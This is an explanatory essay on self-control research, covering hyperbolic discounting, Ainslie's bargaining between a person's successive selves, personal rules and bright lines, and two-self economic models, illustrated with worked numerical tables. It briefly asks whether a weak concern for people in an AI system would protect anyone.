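# Bargaining within a person: what self-control research shows about how weak motives fare, and whether it applies to AI

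## What it means for a motive to be weak

Self-control research studies how people choose when they want conflicting things, and why they so often do what they had earlier decided against. Many of the economists, psychologists and philosophers who study this describe a person as if several motives were bargaining over what to do next. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) claimed that the ways people cope with themselves, such as putting the alarm clock across the room, look much like the ways one person controls another. He declined to say whether people really contain two selves that compete for control.

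A dieter decides after breakfast to give up sweets for a month, but at ten in the evening there is ice cream in the freezer. The dieter might keep to the diet through suppression, which means keeping attention or value away from the competing option, for example by leaving the kitchen or thinking hard about something else. Another way is to make a concession, which is a limited gain for one motive after which it opposes the others less. Allowing one scoop on Saturdays is a concession only if it weakens the craving on other evenings.

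The dieter may also keep to the diet on most evenings but eat the whole tub on a few. This is intermittent control, in which a motive that is weaker on average determines what the person does on some occasions. A motive that is too weak to prevail alone can also prevail when combined with others. At a friend's birthday dinner, the dieter may eat ice cream both because they want it and because they don't want to offend the host. Other people can strengthen either side. Schelling mentions hostesses who tempt a dieter with chocolate and others who help by serving grapefruit. The same dieter can experience all four outcomes in a month.

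### Three measures of weakness

It is harder than it looks to say which of the dieter's motives is weak, because "weak" can mean three things. The person may value the motive's object less than the alternative at the moment of choice. The motive may determine the person's choice on only a small share of occasions. Or it may receive only a small share of resources, such as the person's money, hours or calories. Evidence about self-control often mixes up these senses, though a motive can easily be weak in one and not in another.

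A motive with a lower average strength can prevail more often. Suppose that on each of ten evenings a dieter's diet has a strength of 50 and the wish for ice cream has a strength of 45. The wish is nearly as strong as the diet but never decides what the dieter does. If the wish instead has a strength of 10 on nine evenings and 60 on the tenth, its average strength drops to 15, but it decides one evening in ten. Measuring by resources can give yet another ranking. If the dieter eats 200 calories fewer than usual on each of five days and 1,000 more than usual on the sixth, the diet has prevailed on five days out of six but saved no calories overall.

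Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes a "straight" self that is in command most of the time and a wayward self that needs only occasional control to spoil the straight self's plan. The harm from an occasional lapse depends on the plan. A month's spree costs a saver roughly that month's saving, while one drink breaks a vow of total abstinence.

Conversely, a motive can be very strong and have no control over what happens. Schelling's 1982 lecture opens with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what an untreated wound would do to him, but he begs them to stop anyway. It is hard to imagine a stronger wish at the moment of choice, yet it doesn't stop them. When the story resumes, he shows no sign of resenting what they did.

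People can set aside resources for a motive even when they barely feel it. Schelling observes that his interest in dinner is lowest just after breakfast, yet if someone asks him then what he wants for dinner, he answers carefully. People reserve skiing holidays in summer for the same reason. He contrasts this with a hotel guest who knows he will want to watch the late film and would pay extra for a room with the television disconnected. The guest would pay in the afternoon because by midnight his wish for an early night would be weaker than his wish to watch the film.

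Some motives may also look weak partly because people report on them when they do not feel them. Schelling admits that he writes only when he is awake, so the self that might prefer to stay in bed goes unrepresented. Similarly, a person who fills in a questionnaire about temptation at a desk in mid-morning does not represent the self that feels tempted.

Weak motives may also matter in AI systems. Developers train these systems largely on material that humans produced, so a system might keep a weak concern for people among much stronger aims. How much that concern would help people depends on the way it is weak. The system might always give people a thousandth of its resources, put them first on one occasion in a thousand, or weigh their interests at every choice and always find them outweighed. People disagree about whether slight kindness in an AI would protect anyone, and human self-control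 is one place to look for evidence on how weak motives fare alongside strong ones.

### How strength changes with delay

According to the best-developed theory, a motive's strength at the moment of choice depends on how soon its reward will come. The standard case is a choice between a smaller-sooner reward and a larger-later reward. For the dieter, the ice cream is the smaller-sooner reward and better health is the larger-later one. People discount future rewards, valuing them less the longer they have to wait. The shape of this decline is what matters for self-control.

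Economists traditionally assume an exponential curve:

V = A × e^(−kD)

Here V is the present value of the reward, A its amount, D the delay, and k a number that says how steeply the person discounts. Each further day of waiting takes off the same proportion. The main alternative, which *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models* attributes to the psychologist Mazur, is a hyperbola:

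V = A / (1 + kD)

For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day, the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while a tenth day takes only about 9 per cent off what is left after nine. This difference is enough to reverse a person's preference between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one as both get closer. Suppose the smaller reward is 50 units and the larger one is 90 units a day later. The table compares this hyperbolic discounter with an exponential one whose k is 0.5 per day.

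| Time until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 50 units | Hyperbolic: 90 units, a day later | Exponential: 50 units | Exponential: 90 units, a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16.7 | 22.5 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
| 1 day | 25.0 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| 6 hours | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| None | 50.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 54.6 |

Two days ahead, the hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait for the 90 units. The two rewards have equal value when 50/(1 + D) = 90/(2 + D), which is a quarter of a day, or six hours, before the smaller reward. After that the discounter prefers the 50 units, although neither reward has changed. For the exponential discounter, the larger reward is always worth about 9 per cent more, however far away the rewards are. A much more impatient exponential discounter, with k above 0.59, would take the 50 units, but would have planned to from the start.

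In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) proved when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will still carry it out, assuming nothing unexpected happens. If the discount depends on how far off a date is, they will do so only if the discount rate is constant, as in exponential discounting. Someone with a constant rate who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division when 1957 arrives. Strotz distinguished a date's distance from its place on the calendar. Caring more about champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday doesn't make someone change the plan, since the birthday does not move, but caring more about the date because it is getting close can.

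Anyone whose discount curve is not exponential is in what Strotz called an "intertemporal tussle" with himself. If he does not notice the conflict, he becomes a spendthrift. If he notices it, he can precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Or he can accept that he won't follow some plans and choose among those he would, in which case the later motive shapes the plan before it has any strength.

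The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who wants to save for retirement but, each time a chance to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence. Her wish to save may be the stronger motive on nearly every day of the year but the weaker one on the few days when she has to decide. So a motive can be stronger most of the time and still almost never determine what a person chooses.

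*Neurocognitive function among individuals with problematic social media use* reports that a number of studies have found that the hyperbola fits people's choices about delayed rewards better than the exponential does. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who brought the hyperbola into the study of self-control, used to try the idea out on rooms full of people. According to Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, more than half usually said they would rather have a cheque for $100 now than one for $200 in three years. When Ainslie moved both cheques six years further off, virtually everyone picked the $200.

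*Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* reports that in an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, 82 per cent of participants took the earlier reward when they could have it at once, and 37 per cent when it was 26 weeks away. The two figures come from different groups, so the experiment did not show that any individual's preference changed. Keren and Roelofsma also suggested that people may treat an immediate reward as certain and a delayed one as doubtful, and the effect shrank a great deal when both rewards were made uncertain. Several other supporting studies used a procedure that could detect reversals only in the predicted direction. Few researchers have brought the same people back months later to see whether they switch, and the results are mixed. The difference between near and distant choices is therefore better supported than the claim that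 a given dieter's preference reverses as the evening comes.

Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, offer an explanation of flips that does not require a hyperbola. They point out that laboratory choices vary from trial to trial and with the wording of the options, and that some settings reverse the usual bias towards the short term. In their model, people discount consistently, but only as far ahead as they have mentally simulated, and ignore anything later. They cite a study in which heroin addicts completed a story about a man who begins to think about his future. The addicts' stories extended nine days ahead on average, compared with 4.7 years for a comparison group. On this view, a long-range motive is weak at the moment of choice because the person has not pictured what it is for, and picturing it should make the motive stronger. The model is theoretical so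 far, though they cite a small literature in which helping people to think about the future improved their choices.

Another challenge is that the flip may not be a mistake. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* argues that an agent who maximises reward per unit of time would also switch from the smaller reward to the larger as both recede. In the worked example, suppose that each choice takes up the waiting time plus one day before the next chance comes. Then 50 units at once is 50 units a day, and 90 units after a day's wait is 90 over two days, or 45 a day. With both two days further off, the rates are 16.7 and 22.5. These rates are the same as the hyperbolic values in the table. A reversal would then be irrational only if it came at the wrong delay, and the late-evening wish for ice cream could not be dismissed as an error merely because it was absent at breakfast.

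### Selves that take turns and selves present together

The idea of a divided self is much older than discount curves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* sets out Socrates' argument for it in book 4 of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates starts from the principle that one thing cannot have opposite states in the same part of itself, towards the same object, at the same time. Yet a thirsty person sometimes wants to drink but, having thought about it, also wants not to, and refrains. Socrates concludes that the soul must have at least two parts, appetite and reason. He adds a third, spirit, which is the source of ambition and anger, and calls it reason's natural ally against appetite, although it can change sides in a corrupted soul. This is an early statement of the alliance outcome. The thirsty person's appetite loses but is not suppressed in the narrow sense, because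 the person still feels thirsty while refraining.

Plato's argument works only if the parts are present at the same time, but the selves in Strotz and Schelling take turns. Schelling distinguishes these selves from ordinary moods, which do not conflict. A person can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night, with an inner referee dividing time and money between the two. The cases that interest Schelling have no referee. Each self is in command part of the time and has strong preferences about what happens when another takes over. A smoker who is worried about his lungs wants to keep himself from smoking later, when he will want to smoke. Schelling acknowledges Ainslie's early work and the philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He notes that Winston and Margolis do recognise a referee, and is not sure whether they differ from him in perception or only in method.

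Discounting fits the model of selves that take turns. It also gives a reason why one side wins a particular contest, which Ainslie found missing in Plato. The winner is the side whose reward has the higher discounted value at that moment. Scott-Kakures doubts that this explains weakness of will rather than merely representing it. The writer John Cheever recorded in his journals that he woke at three in the morning disgusted by drink and reached for the whiskey bottle every noon. A reversal of preference describes that cycle well. But philosophers have mostly worried about conflicts in which both motives are present at once, as when a person with the bottle already in his hand judges that it would be better to put it down.

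How a weak motive fares depends partly on whether it is present at the same time as the stronger one or takes turns with it. If the two are present together, the stronger can suppress the weaker, or both can influence the result, as when a dieter has a small scoop. If they take turns, each naturally has only intermittent control, and a bargain is hard to strike. A reviewer of Schelling in Partisan Review (1984) observed that selves present only in sequence cannot talk to each other. The dieter at breakfast can offer a scoop on Saturday, but the self that would have to keep the other side of the deal does not appear until ten at night.

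Ainslie argues that a person's successive selves can bargain by predicting what later selves will do. *What is PICOECONOMICS?*, his summary of the theory, describes their relationship as "limited warfare" and compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating over many rounds, although each gains by cheating in any single round. A dieter who eats sweets tonight has some evidence that she will do so again tomorrow, and a personal rule against sweets gets its force from that evidence.

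## Ainslie's theory of bargaining between a person's interests

Ainslie calls the parties to this bargaining interests. An interest is the set of behaviours within a person that a particular reward has selected for, such as a drinking interest or a sobriety interest. A drinking interest might include taking a route home that passes the pub, keeping friends who never refuse another round, and finding reasons why tonight is different. The person didn't plan this set of behaviours. Each became more frequent because it led to a drink, which rewarded it, so an excuse that worked last month comes to mind more readily this month. This process can make an interest look cunning even though it has no mind of its own.

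### How weak interests survive

Because reward keeps these behaviours going, an interest that never obtained its reward would eventually die out. The reward can be rare, though. Someone who smokes one cigar a year may keep the taste for cigars for life. If Ainslie is right, a weak motive that has lasted must have prevailed at some point, so weak motives normally control behaviour some of the time. This conclusion follows from his definition of an interest, not from observations of people. The reward also need not come from acting on the motive, because Ainslie counts imagination as a source of reward. A dieter who daydreams about ice cream gets some pleasure from the daydream, so her wish for ice cream might last for years without her eating any.

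If the interest with the highest discounted reward wins each contest, people must be able to compare all rewards on a single scale. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, argue that they can, since otherwise some choices would be impossible. They cite brain imaging in which the same reward circuitry responded to an attractive face, a squirt of juice and winning a dollar. Ainslie later added that people usually try out an option several times in imagination before its value reaches the threshold for action. The values vary from one try to the next, so a discount curve shows only the typical result.

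An interest can win even when a competing interest promises more reward. Ainslie explains this by comparing a person to a legislature. A legislator whose bill is too unpopular to pass can attach it to a larger bill that more members support. This corresponds to resolve, in which a person holds to an intention because she regards the present choice as a test case for many later ones. The legislator can also refuse to let opponents speak while holding the floor, which corresponds to suppression. The outcome therefore depends on what goes to a vote and when, as well as on the votes themselves.

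Ainslie and Monterosso compare whatever seems to be in charge of a person to the elected leader of a legislature, who stays in office by making deals among the members. They reject the picture of the will as a monarch who gives orders to unruly subjects. The sides also change with the issue, so the same interest can be impulsive in one contest and self-controlled in another. In one of Ainslie's examples, a person is tempted to play an ill-advised practical joke. The wish to play it is an impulse that has to get past wiser motives, but playing it also takes self-control, because the joker must resist the urge to give the joke away too soon.

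### Commitment and suppression

The simplest tactic against a rival interest is the precommitment that Strotz described. Gastric surgery commits a person to eating less, and telling friends about a vow to give up meat makes breaking it more embarrassing. Precommitment doesn't require much insight. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, some pigeons that consistently chose a small amount of food immediately over a larger amount later would also peck a key beforehand that removed the small, immediate option.

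People can also control their attention and their emotions. A dieter might avoid looking at the dessert menu or prepare herself to feel disgust at the sight of cream. Ainslie and Monterosso include several of Freud's defence mechanisms among these methods, such as denial, which keeps attention away from something, and isolation, which separates it from feeling. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, children waiting for a better treat diverted their attention and tried not to think about how the treat would taste.

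Doing these things while the temptation is present amounts to suppression. Ainslie regards suppression as an extension of an everyday process that keeps competing urges out until an action is over. Someone who decides to jump over a puddle, for example, does not stop in mid-air to scratch an itch or reconsider the jump. This works well for a brief action, but a diet lasts for months, and sooner or later the dieter will compare the options again.

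Ainslie distinguishes the short-term loss from waiting from the added burden of keeping up suppression. In the running example, the short-term loss is 5 units at the moment of choice, the difference between 50 and 45. Ainslie thinks that letting the mind wander is itself rewarding, and that constant vigilance is tiring because it cuts off this reward. He rejects the older idea that willpower is a fuel that runs out, partly because people who only expected a tiring task showed the same drop in self-control as those who had completed one.

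In 2021 Ainslie suggested how a weaker intention could still hold out for some time. If a person's valuations are noisy, the weaker side in a close contest will occasionally win by chance. That may be enough for the person to renew the suppression, because turning attention away may require a smaller lead than settling the matter would. Suppose that a dieter values the ice cream at 50 and the diet at 45, and that each time she compares them, independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 affect both values. The diet then wins about one comparison in four. If she leaves the kitchen on one of those occasions, she skips the next few comparisons, which the ice cream might have won, and to an observer a weak motive seems to be holding off a strong one.

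Random turns help only a motive that is nearly strong enough. If the diet were worth 10 instead of 45, it would come out ahead less than once in a hundred million comparisons. The same mechanism can also favor the ice cream, since a moment when it is ahead may be enough for the dieter to stop thinking about her weight. Ainslie offered the idea as a possible explanation of a common impression and did not test it.

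Some brain imaging is consistent with Ainslie's theory. *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (Ainslie, 2013) describes a study in which he and his colleagues repeatedly offered people what was in effect the same choice, changing the amounts to disguise it. The lateral frontal cortex, a region involved in mental effort, was often more active when people chose the larger, later reward, but mostly in those whose choices wavered the most. Ainslie suggests that these people were compensating for a preference they could not rely on, though he calls this research "far from definitive".

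### Choosing for a whole series

Resolve is supposed to last longer because it changes what the person is choosing between. Aristotle blamed weakness of will on choosing by particulars instead of universals, and Victorian psychologists advised people to bring single actions under a common rule. Neither explained why a rule should be more attractive than the actions it covers. Ainslie explains this by bundling, which means choosing for a series of similar occasions at once, or treating one choice as settling the series.

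Suppose a person chooses every week between 50 units now and 90 units a day later. With k = 1 per day, this week's early reward is worth 50 and the later one 90/2 = 45. Next week's early reward is seven days away and worth 50/8 = 6.25, while the later one is eight days away and worth 90/9 = 10. For the week after, the values are 50/15 = 3.33 and 90/16 = 5.63. The person adds up the values for each option. The table compares her with an exponential discounter for whom each day of waiting halves a reward's value, so this week's rewards are worth 50 and 45 to both of them.

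| Weekly choices in the series | Hyperbolic: always the early reward | Hyperbolic: always the later reward | Hyperbolic: early once, then always later | Exponential: always the early reward | Exponential: always the later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 45.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 45.00 |
| 2 | 56.25 | 55.00 | 60.00 | 50.39 | 45.35 |
| 3 | 59.58 | 60.63 | 65.63 | 50.39 | 45.35 |
| 10 | 68.79 | 76.72 | 81.72 | 50.39 | 45.35 |

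For the hyperbolic discounter, the early rewards are worth more in total when she considers one or two weeks, but the later rewards are worth more when she considers three. This happens with the same rewards because the later reward is worth more relative to the early one in the distant pairs than in the near pair. It is worth 0.9 times as much as the early reward this week, 1.6 times as much next week and 1.69 times as much the week after. The ratio approaches 1.8, the ratio of the undiscounted amounts.

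For the exponential discounter, moving a pair a week into the future divides both its values by 128. The later reward is therefore worth 0.9 times as much as the early one in every pair, so the early rewards still have the higher total when pairs are added together. Distant rewards also add very little to the total. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, compares how the two discounters value a series of ten equal rewards at regular intervals, with both curves set so that the first reward is worth 1 unit in advance. The series is worth 3.08 units to the hyperbolic discounter and 1.11 to the exponential one. Experiments have found that students and rats both become more patient when they choose for several occasions at once.

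Bundling helps a motive that is weak at the moment of choice only if that motive is stronger from a distance. In this example, the motive for the later reward is stronger from a distance, and choosing for the whole series makes the pairs that are still distant count in the present decision. If the later reward were 40 units instead of 90, it would be worth less than the early one in every pair, so a rule covering more weeks would not make waiting the better choice.

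Ainslie notes "an obvious hitch", which is that the person can take the 50 units this week and resolve to wait on every later occasion. Over three weeks that plan is worth 50 + 10 + 5.63 = 65.63, compared with 60.63 for always waiting. The difference is exactly 5 units however long the series is. Next week, making another exception will again be worth more than waiting. Unless something ties this week's choice to the later ones, she will therefore make an exception every week and never wait.

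### The bargain between successive selves

Ainslie argues that a person treats her present choice as evidence about her later ones. He calls this recursive self-prediction because she bases her forecast of later choices on her present choice, and the forecast in turn affects that choice. If she expects to break her diet, for example, she has little reason to go hungry tonight.

The weekly example shows why Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table lists how much tonight's self values each combination of choices over three weeks.

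| | Her later selves wait | Her later selves take the early reward |
|---|---|---|
| She waits tonight | 60.63 | 54.58 |
| She takes the early reward tonight | 65.63 | 59.58 |

Tonight, the dieter gains 5 units by taking the early reward, whatever her later selves do. But if they will all choose as she does, waiting is better, at 60.63 units against 59.58. In a dilemma between two people, each can hope to cheat while the other cooperates. The dieter finds it harder to hope for this, because the other players are her later selves, who will know what she did.

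Waiting can be worthwhile even if tonight's choice doesn't settle the later ones, provided that it changes her expectations enough. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that she will wait either on all the later occasions or on none. Over three weeks, it is worth 6.04 units more to her if all her later selves wait than if they all give in. Waiting tonight loses her 5 units, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that they will wait by more than 83 percentage points. Over ten weeks the difference is 12.93 units, and an increase of 39 points is enough. A rule that covers a long series can therefore be worth following even when the person has more doubt about whether she will keep it.

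The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that this is not a proper repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two people who play over many rounds can punish each other for cheating, but next week's dieter can't punish tonight's for eating ice cream. Ainslie accepts this but replies that punishment isn't necessary. A recovering alcoholic avoids a drink because it would make her future sobriety less credible, and without the prospect of staying sober later she has little reason to stay sober now.

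He illustrates the reply with a game in which people in a room take turns choosing either a dollar for themselves or ten cents for everyone in the room. With thirty players, everyone gets $3 if all choose the ten cents and $1 if all choose the dollar, but any single player is 90 cents better off taking the dollar. Someone who sees several others take the dollar has less reason to expect ten cents from the rest, and so may take the dollar too out of discouragement, which has the same effect as retaliating would.

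The reply works only if tonight's choice influences the later ones. If the choice were merely a sign of what sort of person the dieter is, skipping the ice cream would do nothing to change what she eats later. Ainslie avoids this problem by making her prediction of what she will do next week one of the causes of what she does. His theory therefore requires a person who remembers her earlier choices, treats them as evidence, and changes course when the evidence changes.

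### Exceptions and bright lines

A personal rule is one that a person sets for a class of choices and keeps because one breach would lower her expectation of keeping it later. The temptation to break it comes mainly from finding a reason to exempt the current choice. An alcoholic might argue that drinking on New Year's Eve would not affect the rest of the year. She could then say the same of her birthday, a friend's birthday, and Saturdays. Ainslie thinks people try out such excuses on themselves and keep the ones they find credible.

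A dieter whose rule allows one scoop of ice cream on Saturdays does not fail by eating it, and the scoop gives her no evidence about what she will do on Tuesday. Ainslie and Monterosso also argue that a rule which removes a large source of pleasure creates an equally large motive to get round it. A Saturday scoop should reduce that motive. Under this theory, a concession can give the weaker interest something and leave the rule intact if its boundary is hard to mistake, but it becomes a precedent for the next concession if the dieter can easily move the boundary.

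Ainslie therefore attaches great importance to bright lines, boundaries that a person cannot blur without noticing. The line between some alcohol and none is bright. Food has no such line, because everyone has to eat and one diet is much like another. Ainslie cites findings that most smokers eventually give up for good and about half of alcoholics recover, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. These figures fit his theory but are weak evidence for it. Dieters also have to cope with hunger, which doesn't go away after a few months of abstinence, and the studies measured success in different ways.

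Ainslie compares bright lines to the way countries have avoided using nuclear weapons. Countries haggle over tariffs all the time, and a small breach doesn't wreck the system, but they hold to a complete ban on using nuclear weapons because nobody knows where limited use would stop. He interprets Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to admit helplessness against drink in the same way, as giving up trying to judge which drinks are safe. The organisation's advice to stay sober one day at a time suits someone who has broken so many grand resolutions that she can no longer believe in another, but can still believe in a promise about today.

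### What rules cost

Personal rules have side effects, and Ainslie and Monterosso think people seldom recognise that willpower causes them. One is rigidity. When a choice matters mostly as a precedent, the person stops paying attention to what it is worth in itself. A dieter may refuse a slice of her daughter's wedding cake because she fears how she will judge the decision tomorrow. Each time she keeps the rule, relaxing it becomes harder.

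The most effective rules don't necessarily serve a person best. A rule needs a clear test of whether she has kept it, so rules about money or calories are easier to make than rules about friendship or a good night's sleep. Someone who resolves to save as much as possible can become a miser without ever deciding that money matters more than everything else. Ainslie and Monterosso call this compulsion and regard it as the opposite of impulsiveness. The motives that lose out may be important to her but hard to measure.

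A lapse can also do much more damage than the act itself. One cigarette does little harm to the lungs, but it can destroy the smoker's belief that she has given up, and that belief was what kept her from smoking. To save her other resolutions, she may decide that the lapse belonged to a special category. Ainslie gives the example of a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She could conclude that she is a coward in general, but it is safer to conclude "I can't talk in class" and stop trying. The same can happen with eating doughnuts or losing one's temper at incompetent clerks. The person then expects to fail in that area, which makes failure more likely.

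In effect, she has given in to the impulse in one kind of situation, where it now meets almost no resistance, even though it may be too weak to threaten the rest of her life. Someone who watched her only in that situation would therefore think the impulse overwhelming, although it would look weak in a count of all her choices. At the extreme, a person may have broken so many promises to herself that she cannot think of one she would believe. Ainslie likens this stage of addiction to bankruptcy.

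People may also have reasons not to notice their lapses. A person is more likely to give in to an impulse if she doesn't recognise what she is doing, and more likely to stay confident in her rule if she ignores the lapse. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that this is how money disappears despite a strict budget, and how people who "eat like a bird" put on weight. A person's own account of her self-control will therefore probably understate how often she acts on the weaker motive.

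A regular lapse sometimes serves both a person's short-range and long-range interests. Ainslie and Monterosso describe drinkers who are so inhibited when sober that an occasional binge gives them experiences their rules would never allow. Because the binge ends, it does limited harm. The long-range interest may be better served by this cycle of drunkenness and sobriety than by permanent sobriety under the same rules, in which case it helps the short-range interest win now and then. Ainslie and Monterosso rely mostly on clinical lore for this claim, and a drinker looking for an excuse could easily give the same account.

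### How well the theory holds up

Ainslie and Monterosso concede that controlled experiments probably can't isolate recursive self-prediction, because it takes place inside a person and changes as she thinks. They rely partly on a thought experiment called Monterosso's problem. A smoker who is trying to give up badly wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a packet a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary, because one more cigarette will hardly hurt her. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future smoking isn't already settled. Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that today's cigarette matters as a precedent.

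In the prisoner's dilemma table, the angel decides which column the smoker is in, and the early reward is worth more in either column. The problem shows that the reason to abstain depends on a link between present and future choices, but it doesn't show what kind of link. A cigarette today might make her smoke tomorrow by strengthening a physical craving, without any self-prediction, and the angel removes both the physical link and the one through self-prediction. Better evidence about the kind of link comes from an experiment Ainslie cites, in which alcoholics felt a craving after a drink they believed was alcoholic, whether or not it was.

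The economists Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann tried to observe self-prediction directly and found little of it. In their experiment, two hundred adults worked on long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Before the first task, the participants said how much they expected to revise their plans for the second based on how the first went. They showed little awareness that they could learn anything about their second performance from their first. Ainslie replied that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their plans as resolutions. His objection is reasonable, but his central mechanism still lacks a direct demonstration.

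Ainslie's claim that resolve needn't take effort is also disputed. He points to Orthodox Jewish smokers who feel no urge to smoke on the Sabbath, and to flight attendants who feel none in the air. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, reply that these people aren't using willpower, because willpower is resistance to a temptation and they are not tempted. They would classify the smokers' behaviour as a habit formed through earlier resolve. They also argue more generally that resolve requires a person to think of a single choice as an instance of a pattern, and that this kind of abstraction always has some cost. Since Ainslie himself defines effort as the cost of operating a method of self-control, they conclude that all resolve takes effort.

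Massin and Gauchot's argument succeeds on Ainslie's definitions, though the effort in question could be very small. The disagreement matters more for what happens to the losing motive. If Ainslie is right, a credible enough rule can keep a craving from arising without any struggle, whereas if Massin and Gauchot are right, the craving fades only after the person has struggled against it and won many times. On both accounts, a motive can stop being felt in one setting and remain strong in another, so not feeling tempted does not show that the motive has gone.

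Inzlicht and Friese (2021), in *Willpower is overrated*, go further by doubting that willpower does people much good. They argue that the people who are best at reaching their goals rely on routines and good habits. Ainslie answers that a good habit is usually the result of successful resolve. Someone who runs every morning may no longer think about it, but if she skips a few days without an excuse, the habit soon collapses, which wouldn't happen if repetition alone had sustained it. Tests could therefore distinguish habits sustained by resolve from those sustained by repetition alone. Without such tests, Ainslie could count both visible struggle and its absence as evidence of resolve, which would make his theory very hard to refute.

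The two papers were among 26 commentaries on Ainslie's account of willpower that appeared together in 2021. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) found no apparent disagreement among the commentators that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, though some thought other models could explain the same behaviour, for example because a delayed reward is also a riskier one. Agreement among invited commentators doesn't settle the matter. When researchers fitted curves to each adult's financial choices separately, an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbola for about half of them.

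This is a serious difficulty, since bundling doesn't change the choices of a true exponential discounter. Ainslie argues that these adults started out as hyperbolic discounters and learned to compensate. Someone who follows a strict personal rule about money, such as never accepting less than a certain rate of return, will make choices that look exponential. He notes that children and animals discount hyperbolically, and that adults still discount steeply when the reward is relief from boredom or an unpleasant noise, where few people have such rules. That makes his explanation plausible, but we can't tell from an exponential curve whether a person learned to be consistent or always was. The best test would be to measure how the same children discount as they grow up.

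Other critics think the theory pays too little attention to feeling. Lewis (2017), in *Once More, with Feeling! Reply to Ainslie*, calls the bargaining model powerful but objects that it deals mostly with the cognitive side of choice, when emotion, personality and development also shape what people do. Loewenstein and Carbone titled a 2024 paper *Self-control ≠ temporal discounting*, and Loewenstein had long argued that hunger, craving and other aroused states cause much impulsive behaviour. If so, a weak motive might prevail without any bargain, simply because the stronger appetite has subsided for an hour. Ainslie agrees that arousal makes temptation worse. But people also put off filling in forms, buy houses against their better judgement and fail to save for retirement, and some of these decisions take longer than anyone stays aroused.

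## Economic models of two selves and a test on grocery records

Ainslie's theory explains why a motive might prevail on a particular evening, but it has no formula for how much the losing motive gets. Several economists have built two-self models of a person that make it possible to calculate this. The results vary widely because the models differ in what the selves can do to each other.

### Planners, doers and rations

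*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) divides a person into a planner, which cares about the person's whole life, and a long succession of doers, which are short-sighted (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017). The planner can make spending less pleasant for a doer, for example through guilt. It can also limit what a doer has to spend, as a pension scheme does by taking money out of each month's pay. Even a planner with complete control would let every doer have something, because the planner consumes nothing itself and gets satisfaction only from what the doers consume.

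The planner and the doer exist at the same time, unlike the successive selves that Strotz described. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) argues that the evidence of the past three decades fits the planner-doer model better than models in which successive selves play a strategic game against one another. He thinks those models treat people as if they could deliberate quickly and without effort. Shefrin is not a neutral judge, because he helped invent the planner-doer model.

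Thaler and Shefrin's model deals only with saving. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, offer a more general one. A short-run self makes every actual choice and cares only about the present period. A long-run self has the same tastes but also cares about later periods, and it can change what the short-run self wants at a cost to both of them. In the simplest version,

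cost of restraint = γ × (utility of the most tempting option − utility of the chosen option)

Utility is economists' measure of satisfaction, and γ says how hard the person finds restraint. Suppose that her utility is the logarithm of what she spends, and that she multiplies it by a discount factor δ for each period she has to wait. Her best plan is then to save the same fraction of her wealth in every period:

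fraction saved = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

With a δ of 0.9 and effortless restraint (γ = 0), she saves 90 per cent of her wealth each period and spends 10 per cent. She spends 18 per cent if γ is 1 and 40 per cent if it is 5. The short-run self would like to spend everything, and it has more influence on spending when restraint is harder. The two selves compromise in every period, and neither ever takes full control.

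She can avoid having to restrain herself if she decides how much to spend when there is nothing to buy. Fudenberg and Levine imagine that each period begins at a bank and ends at a nightclub. At the bank nothing tempts the short-run self, so she withdraws the 10 per cent that she would ideally spend. At the nightclub she spends all of it without a struggle. This ration works like precommitment, though it resembles a concession. The short-run self wants to spend as much as ever but has no cash left.

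The ration does not cover unexpected money. Fudenberg and Levine's equations imply that she will spend all of a windfall if it is no more than γ times the cash in her pocket. With $300 in her pocket and a γ of 0.35, she would spend all of a $105 windfall by morning, but she would save part of anything larger.

The model also produces preference reversals without a hyperbolic discount curve. When both rewards are still in the future, the short-run self is indifferent between them, so the long-run self can choose the larger one without exerting self-control. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, choosing the larger one requires self-control, which lowers utility.

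### When giving way helps

Fudenberg and Levine's later paper, *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* (2011), explores what happens if each additional bit of restraint is harder than the last. They had argued for this partly from experiments in which people busy with another mental task ate more dessert. If it holds, reversals should be rarer when the rewards are unlikely, because an improbable reward is less tempting and restraint is then disproportionately easy. Keren and Roelofsma had found this pattern in the experiment on immediate and delayed rewards described earlier. Fudenberg and Levine learned of those data only after they had written their first paper, which makes the match more convincing.

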